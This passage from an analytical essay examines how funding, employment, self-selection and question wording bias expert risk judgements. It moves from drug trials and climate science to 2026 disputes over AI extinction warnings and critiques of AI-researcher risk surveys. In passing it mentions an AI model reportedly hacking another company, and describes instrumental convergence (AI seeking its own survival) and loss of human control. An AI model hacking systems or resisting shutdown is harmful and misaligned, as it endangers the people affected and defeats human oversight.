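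Lundh and colleagues also found that company-funded studies were less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. Choosing better drugs wouldn't explain this, because a good drug should produce good results and conclusions to match, so some of the difference is probably distortion. An outsider would have trouble detecting it from a study's methods, because the company-funded studies did as well as the others on the standard measures and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment).

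A trial's results may depend on whether a company pays for all of it or only part. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of 106 funded jointly by industry and others. Both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

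### Who employs the expert

Experts' opinions about danger are similarly associated with who employs them. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public about how chemicals affect health. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Where the data don't settle a question like this, experts have to use their judgement, and their interests can influence them most easily.

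The political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found much the same in a larger survey, of 1,011 scientists and engineers, about nuclear waste, reported in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Those in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories or as business consultants. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the association with employers remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for discipline.

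The split within government suggests that whether an expert works in the public or private sector is a poor guide to the expert's interests. The federal government had to find somewhere to bury the most radioactive waste, and the states were where it might go. Taxpayers pay both federal and state scientists, but the scientists' employers wanted different answers.

Neither survey shows that employers changed anyone's mind. A toxicologist who thinks that most chemicals are dangerous is less likely to apply to a chemical company, so selection could produce the same pattern. Experts in industry may also know more about how their own products behave. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they changed jobs. The surveys also don't show which group was closest to the truth, since the industry toxicologists may have been too calm, the university toxicologists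 too worried, or both.

### Why experts might understate a danger

Some pressures to understate risks don't depend on money. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists usually err towards understatement, although climate sceptics often accuse them of alarmism. They compared earlier projections with later observations, mainly using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated fewer. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama."

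Sea level is one of their examples. The IPCC's 2001 report gave a best estimate of less than 2 millimetres of rise a year after 1990, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. The next report, in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any rapid acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand the process well enough to quantify it. The omission was cautious by scientific standards, but it made the range less alarming.

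Brysse and colleagues trace the tendency to understate risks to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and detachment, and they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. A false alarm can also hurt a scientist's reputation more than a missed danger does. The IPCC's 2007 report caused an international scandal by wrongly stating that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A sea-level estimate that turns out to be a few centimetres low doesn't cause comparable embarrassment.

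Brysse and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the IPCC, because many authors must agree on its reports and governments must approve the summaries. Individual scientists who talk to newspapers may be less restrained. Brysse and colleagues also chose which cases to discuss, and global temperatures had risen roughly as the models predicted. Still, they show that a field can understate a danger while its critics accuse it of exaggerating, so the accusation is poor evidence of which way the field leans.

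Overconfidence may also depend on how close someone is to the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who designed and tested the systems were quite uncertain about their accuracy, because they knew what could go wrong. People one step removed, who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the data, were much more confident. Opponents of the missiles, including supporters of bombers, were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a rough graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

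O'Donovan and colleagues use this idea to argue for scepticism about anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. The trough supports that conclusion for managers, investors and officials who rely on what engineers tell them, but not for the engineers, who also have a stake yet are less certain.

Working closely with something doesn't always make people humble about it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent years among climate modellers. Her *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) reports that some spoke as if their models were the real climate, and that atmospheric scientists who worked with observations could be more aware of the models' faults. People who build something can become attached to it, especially if they rarely see it fail.

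MacKenzie's claim also concerns certainty, which is different from calm. An uncertain missile engineer is less sure that the missile will hit its target, and an uncertain AI engineer is less sure that the safeguards will work. If the certainty trough exists in AI, the people closest to the technology should be equally wary of promises that it is under control and claims that it will certainly kill everyone.

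### The dispute over extinction warnings in autumn 2026

People made nearly all of these arguments about one another in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." He wrote in a post that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. The post passed 150 million views within days, Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning.

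According to the summary at the top of science writer Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more." The article itself is more qualified. Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical marketing, and he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he complains that journalists didn't ask how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had hacked another company. Ball replies that he could have made up that story himself, without inside knowledge.

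Ball's argument is better than the one about reliability. If a warning rests only on public facts, an outsider who already knows them learns little from the insider's account. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) partly confirms his point. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what competition would lead to. His resignation therefore gave outsiders little direct evidence about the risk, but it did tell them something about what people with access to unreleased systems believe, which they could not have supplied themselves.

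Coxon also wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt." The denial is almost no evidence of sincerity, since someone carrying out a marketing stunt would deny it too. His conduct is better evidence. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He also criticised OpenAI in the same post, though he still holds shares in it. This makes it likely that he was sincere, but sincerity doesn't make his opinion stronger evidence than that of any other sincere researcher with his experience. He may also have gained something other than money, since few 27-year-old researchers have had so large an audience.

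Earlier resignations had produced similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. They did so when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which looks like testimony against interest. One of them, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, though unlike Coxon he had not yet done so.

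These supporters selected themselves. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine researchers and executives who warned of the danger, including Coxon. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and those who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to speak up while millions were reading. Nine sincere warnings show that the concern exists inside the companies, but not how common it is.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior employees have more information, so they may be more concerned because of what they have learned. But they also often joined early, when most recruits came from the AI safety community, so selection would also produce this pattern. It would be more informative to know whether people who arrived unconcerned became worried as they learned more.

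Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when speaking to the press. This would be an example of least drama, and Marks's and Hubinger's posts give the claim some support. Yet the norm of restraint that Brysse and colleagues describe seems weak in an industry whose leaders predict the end of all disease. Anthropic even warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," although companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

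Ball suspects, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that alarm can be a sales technique, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. He adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and that journalists rarely examine where the warnings come from. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten all investors away. That fits Ball's suspicion, but investors may instead have ignored the warnings or bought shares in spite of them.

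The people in this dispute have incentives in both directions.

| Group | Incentives towards alarm | Incentives towards calm |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Danger makes the product sound powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals | Regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers cost money |
| Employees with shares | Worried colleagues may expect them to agree, and hype can raise the share price | A halt to development would make the shares worth less, and people like to think their work is harmless |
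| Safety researchers | Their funding and status depend on the danger | They may lose access and influence if they sound extreme |
| Critics who study present harms | Fear of AI brings attention to their subject too | Extinction competes with fraud, deepfakes and copyright for attention |
| Government officials | A threat justifies larger budgets and wider powers | They want the technology for the economy and the armed forces |

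The table shows a possible motive for bias in every group, so a motive alone is little reason to dismiss any of them. Evidence that an incentive changed someone's opinion is more useful, and Bengio offers an example. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. As someone who has changed his mind, he may exaggerate how badly he used to reason. But his account fits what he had to gain at the time, and it describes a bias towards underestimating the risk.

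Most employees of AI companies seem to have stronger incentives to understate the risk than to overstate it, since a serious effort to prevent the danger could stop the work that pays them. Selection has the opposite effect among safety staff, because people who already worry about the risk are more likely to take those jobs. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

### When worried people leave

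In an article published in October 2026, Bengio urges people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. If they follow this advice, the share of staff who are worried will fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried, and half of those 400 resign. A survey would show 40% worried before the resignations and 25% afterwards. A newspaper could truthfully report that concern had fallen among the people closest to the technology.

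Outside groups that hire worried researchers would seem more alarmed as a result. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer ones. As more worried researchers move to such places, the gap in concern between outsiders and insiders will grow. Someone who sees only the gap might conclude that people worry less once they know the technology from the inside.

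Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, primarily because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure would have left OpenAI with a staff that was less worried on average and given Anthropic a worried staff from the start. The kind of people who join Anthropic may now be changing because the company has become so valuable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that people are joining for the wrong reasons.

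People who leave can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Bengio concedes that employees have access to far more information than the public, and a researcher who left a year ago has not seen the newest systems. Those who stay may also be worried. Coxon described an almost resigned atmosphere, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

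An outsider can reduce the problem by asking everyone who worked at a company on a particular date, wherever they work now, what they think. Asking what they thought when they joined, as De Cruz did with philosophers, would also help. If most of those who joined without any worries have since become worried, the company's hiring can't explain their worries.

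## Testing a survey for bias: AI researchers on extinction

In the dispute of autumn 2026, outsiders heard mostly from researchers who had decided to speak up. A survey sent to a whole field also reaches those who stayed quiet, but they can still ignore it. If the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the result has non-response bias. It may also reflect a framing effect, meaning that people would have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. Critics have looked hard for both problems in the finding that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad.

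### The 2023 survey

The figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran that October (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The survey team listed everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people whose addresses worked.

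Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. One asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Each respondent saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random.

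| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform people at everything | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon," and it does not appear to have published them since. Opinion may well have changed. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing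 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The difference could come from a real change of opinion, a different question or different respondents.

### What a 5% median means

Half of the respondents gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, but that doesn't mean researchers agree on 5%. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Only two of them say 5%, yet their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, which is very close to the real result for the second question in the table. Their answers are also about as spread out as the real ones.

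The mean is so much higher because of a few very high answers. Without the person who said 80%, it would fall to 9.2%, while the median would stay at 5%. One can argue for using the mean when a decision needs a single probability, as with the chemical plant. The median and the share of people above some threshold are better for finding out whether concern is widespread. On the first question in the table, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%.

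The respondents share a concern, but they are far from a consensus that the harm will happen. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

The 5% also combines extinction with the possibility that people live on permanently under the control of machines. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, admits in AI Impacts' *FAQ* responding to critics that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. She thinks extinction may have received only a small part of it, since some respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments.

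### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers who received the invitation did not respond. If they were just busy, the respondents would be much like a random sample. But if worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones, the survey would overstate how many researchers are worried. The published figures make it possible to calculate how large that difference in response rates would have to be to change the result. The table starts from the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

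| Response rate of researchers who would say 5% or more, compared with the rest | Share of all researchers who would say 5% or more |
|---|---|
| The same | 58% |
| 1.37 times as high | 50% |
| Twice as high | 41% |
| Three times as high | 31% |

In the second row, about 17% of the more worried researchers answered and about 13% of the others did. Even that small gap would bring the true median down to about 5%, and a slightly larger one would push it below 5%. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who responds. The finding that many researchers take the risk seriously is much less sensitive, because even if the more worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, almost a third of the field would still put the risk at 5% or more.

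Grace argues that a large difference is unlikely because the invitation was vague. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to answer based on their views on extinction. This is a good precaution but an imperfect one, because the emails named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys, one of which had been among the most discussed papers of 2017. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates would be weak evidence anyway, since a logo could attract some worried people and put off as many unworried ones.

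Other critics suspected that people had quit the survey in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace answers this convincingly. About 95% of those who answered anything got to the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. She calculates that even if all the missing answers had come from the least concerned respondents, the medians would still be 5%.

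That leaves the people who looked at the first pages and closed the survey without answering anything. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." According to AI Impacts, around 15% of those who looked at the questions did this, which would be about 490 people. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the 58% would fall to 49%. That assumption is extreme, because extinction first came up on the third page and many of them had probably left by then.

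AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average researcher, those in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. The citation figure fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems generous given these numbers.

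Unequal response rates distort the result only if the groups also differ in opinion. Respondents in industry and in universities both had a median of 5%. Those who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, and people in Asia were less likely to respond, so correcting for that would probably make researchers look more worried. The comparison is reassuring about the traits that AI Impacts could look up, but those don't include the opinions of people who never answered. It also shows that gaps in response rates larger than the one in the table's second row are common.

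Mitchell also objected to the choice of whom to invite. AI Impacts did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics, where many researchers study present harms such as discrimination, so the survey would have had this gap even if everyone invited had responded.

### Asking the people who stayed silent

The most direct check is to get answers from some of the people who didn't respond. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. They sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, urging them to answer and explaining that this would help to reveal bias, and three replied.

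Müller and Bostrom compared the three late respondents with earlier ones only on when they expected advanced AI to arrive, and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. Because 25 of the 28 still had not replied, this is almost no evidence about non-respondents' timelines, and none about how dangerous they thought AI would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Researchers most need to hear from people who reject a survey's premise, but those people are probably the hardest to persuade to respond.

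The same survey shows how much uneven response can shift an average.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

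The overall mean was 18%, largely because the most worried group also had the highest response rate. Weighting each group by the number of people Müller and Bostrom invited lowers the mean to about 12%. This correction still assumes that, within each group, the people who answered had similar views to those who didn't. That is hard to believe of the Greek researchers, because only 26 of 250 answered.

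Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If AI Impacts offered $1,000 to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers and most of them accepted, their answers would be a good guide to what the whole field thinks. If their median were also 5%, there would be little reason to worry about non-response.

### How much the wording matters

Dietterich objected in particular to having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The objection is fair against anyone who quotes the answers without mentioning the assumption. But the three direct questions about extinction did not include the assumption, and their mean answers were 14% to 19%, compared with 9% for the question that did. If the assumption had inflated people's answers, the means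 without it should have been lower.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. One of the three versions partly specified a cause, human inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10% instead of 5%. That is incoherent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Psychologists have often found that people rate a specific story as more likely than the general event that includes it, perhaps because the story is easier to imagine. A more detailed question might therefore have produced even higher estimates.

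In reply to complaints about framing, Grace says that AI Impacts asked about the risk in four ways and got a median of 5% or 10% each time. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a particular phrase. But all four questions asked people to put a percentage on a catastrophe that nobody has ever observed, so comparing the answers can't reveal a distortion that comes from asking for such a number.

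The clearest reason to suspect bias is a study by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues themselves discuss. Some college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in the usual way. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were almost a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but few of them have practice in telling a 1% risk from a 0.001% risk.

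Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would probably write 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts at tiny numbers, and that as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. These are good reasons to doubt that thousands of researchers meant one in a million and wrote 5%. They help less if many researchers had no settled number in mind and chose 5% because it sounded like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out."

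Grace also points out that if people's first figures were a mistake, more thought should have led them to much lower ones, yet people who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher answers. But they may have thought about it more because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues warn in the survey's appendix.

Framing had a large effect on at least one other answer. The forecast of even odds by 2047 was for machines doing every *task* better than people. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date for even odds was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Figures from this survey are probably best treated as rough indications of attitude, since another reasonable wording could have doubled or halved them.

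### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace's best argument against non-response bias uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If people worried about extinction were overrepresented in the survey and raised the median, excluding everyone with much interest in the subject should lower it. She therefore looked only at people who answered "very little" or "a little," meaning that the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal," it was 9%.

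This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that activists produced the 5%. People who can hardly remember thinking about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to publicise it, and only 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

Grace's check deals with worried people who were too keen to answer, but it leaves open other explanations, such as informed sceptics staying away. Dietterich and Dreyfus had both thought a great deal about AI. If many researchers like them refused, their absence would skew the results for those who had thought a lot, and the check removes that whole group, including any sceptics who did respond.

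The check also can't detect a tendency to write 5% for any disaster that seems unlikely but possible. Respondents who had given the matter little thought would, if anything, be more prone to this. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is a little suspicious because AI changed enormously over that period and researchers brought forward their forecasts of when it would overtake people. But the 2016 result is evidence that the concern wasn't created by the publicity around ChatGPT, or by the survey's fame, since few researchers had heard of AI Impacts then.

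Using this group also has a drawback. The less people have thought about a question, the less reason they have to slant their answers, but the weaker their answers are as evidence. A specialist in image recognition who has never considered whether AI could escape human control knows more about AI than a member of the public, but may be close to a novice on this question. The subgroup's answers are good evidence that concern is common in the field, but much weaker evidence that the concern is correct.

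The answers of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject are open to the charge of selection, though these respondents might seem the better guide. The paper's figures for them also conflict. In one table in the appendix to Grace and colleagues, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, their median for that outcome is 5%. Both can't be right, and the 71% is best ignored. Two numbers may have been swapped in the first table, because it also shows this group giving an extremely good outcome little chance, which the second table contradicts too.

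### An open question instead of a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, argue that AI Impacts was wrong to treat researchers as forecasters at all, because asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their views are. So their own survey included the open question to which only 3% answered with an existential risk.

An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but someone then has to sort the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 of them into 51 categories. "Existential risk" received 3.4%, and separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). They put one answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in the disempowerment category, although AI Impacts would have counted that outcome together with extinction. The four categories add up to about 10%,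 or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That is close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest category. So the 3% depends partly on how the researchers defined their categories, much as the 5% depends on wording.

For an outsider, the London survey is the better source on what AI researchers would bring up unprompted, and the AI Impacts survey is better on how many of them would dismiss extinction.

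The London survey is also more exposed to non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors, offered no payment, and acknowledge that respondents were probably not typical. They give a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace says it was 4%. The two figures count people at different stages of the survey. About 7.6% of those invited started it, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% remained in the final analysis. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, which were 5.3% for London and 14% for AI Impacts.

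### Knowledge or selection

A survey can also ask what respondents know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked 111 experts how familiar they were with particular ideas, and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the experts who knew another safety concept well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

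Field thinks that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, the calm experts are like doctors who haven't read the latest studies of a drug's side effects, and an outsider should give more weight to the experts who know the research. But people may instead learn these terms because they are already worried. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of homeopathy are more likely than average to believe in it, but that isn't evidence that it works.

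The data don't show which reading is right, and the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. A few respondents could have produced most of this correlation. About ten were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study, and they were far more worried than the others. If familiarity and concern were unrelated among 90 experts, and another ten scored two standard deviations higher on both, the correlation between familiarity and concern across all 100 would be about 0.26, slightly stronger than the one Field found.

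Field's survey included a small experiment in which each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If unfamiliarity explained the experts' calm, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did, but Field found no clear difference. This counts only a little against that explanation, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

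Someone could also easily report Field's respondents as either worried or relaxed. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can be real and still be overstated.

Selection has a stronger effect on surveys of people who work on the danger itself. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, ahead of a meeting on such risks. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The lowest estimate was 5%, about the same as the median researcher's in 2023. The leaders probably know the arguments better than most AI researchers do. But very few people who had studied the arguments and found them unconvincing would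 have become leaders in the field or gone to the meeting, so the group's median can't show how persuasive the arguments are to people who examine them.

### An audience that chose to come

The clearest case of self-selection is a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 audience members who answered the same questions both before and after the talk.

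Before Soares spoke, the audience's median answer was that AI had a 40–60% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment. The question was nearly the same as the one that had given a median of 5% among AI researchers, except that it told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded and offered ranges to choose from. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023. These differences seem unlikely to account for a tenfold gap, and the book's title probably explains much of it. About 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

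After the talk, a conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions, the median answer rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer than before, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 didn't change theirs.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
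| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect, since the others had heard the arguments before. The experts' 20% is two people, who may have changed their minds for many reasons. Politeness or social pressure may also explain some of the upward movement, though the answers were anonymous. The comparison also omits the 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left early because they were unimpressed.

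Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, comparing the hypothesis that the audience tended to move upwards with the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the event changed people's answers. But a skilled speaker with an hour and a receptive audience could probably raise concern about a harmless technology too, so the likelihood ratio of the shift as evidence that AI is dangerous is close to 1.

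Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew little, unlike in Field's survey. One would expect this difference if most people who knew little and weren't worried had not attended. After the talk, those who had known least were the most worried.

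## Comparing experts with outsiders and with their own record

Surveys can show how many researchers are worried about a danger, but not whether they are right to worry. One way to find out is to check how the experts' earlier predictions turned out. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because a claim only experts can judge today may be one anyone can check later. Suppose an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Hardly anyone can judge the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. An expert who passes several such checks can then vouch for others, so a novice doesn't have to check everyone.

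Checking forecasts against outcomes works badly for rare and distant harms. Suppose a worried group puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a calm group puts it at 0.38%. If humans go extinct, no one will be left to check the forecasts. If they survive, the worried group will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the calm group 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03 in favour of the calm group, which is almost no evidence.

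An outsider can check predictions about nearer events instead, but people who are good at those may not be good at distant ones. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found too little good data to tell whether they are. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, mentions a more encouraging study led by Tetlock, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question over 25 years. The experts were still much less accurate over that period than over two years or less.

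An impressive record can also be easy to earn. If a volcano erupts once a century, someone who predicts every year that it won't erupt will be right 99% of the time without knowing anything about volcanoes. A record is informative only when an outsider can compare it with how a simple rule or another group of people did on the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that Tetlock helps to run, compared experts with outsiders by asking 169 people to estimate the chances of global disasters. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on particular dangers, including about 30 on AI and about ten on nuclear war.

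Tetlock and two colleagues had explained the need for such a project in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They wrote that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. Their solution was to combine definite questions, money and a long argument. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the team spent about six months on definitions. It defined "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

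Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and discussed them a final time after reading what other teams had concluded. They could revise their numbers at each stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

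Paying participants for accuracy was harder for distant dates such as 2100, because they would have to wait too long for the result. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' estimates are also good at forecasting events.

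These were the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. The first row includes all the experts. In each of the other rows, the experts are those who specialised in that risk.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

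The gaps were smaller for catastrophe. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute. They put the chance of extinction from either kind at about 0.01%. The organisers did not ask about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, because climate experts had told them that its effects would be too slow to kill a tenth of humanity in five years. They did ask how much the planet would warm, and the two groups roughly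 agreed.

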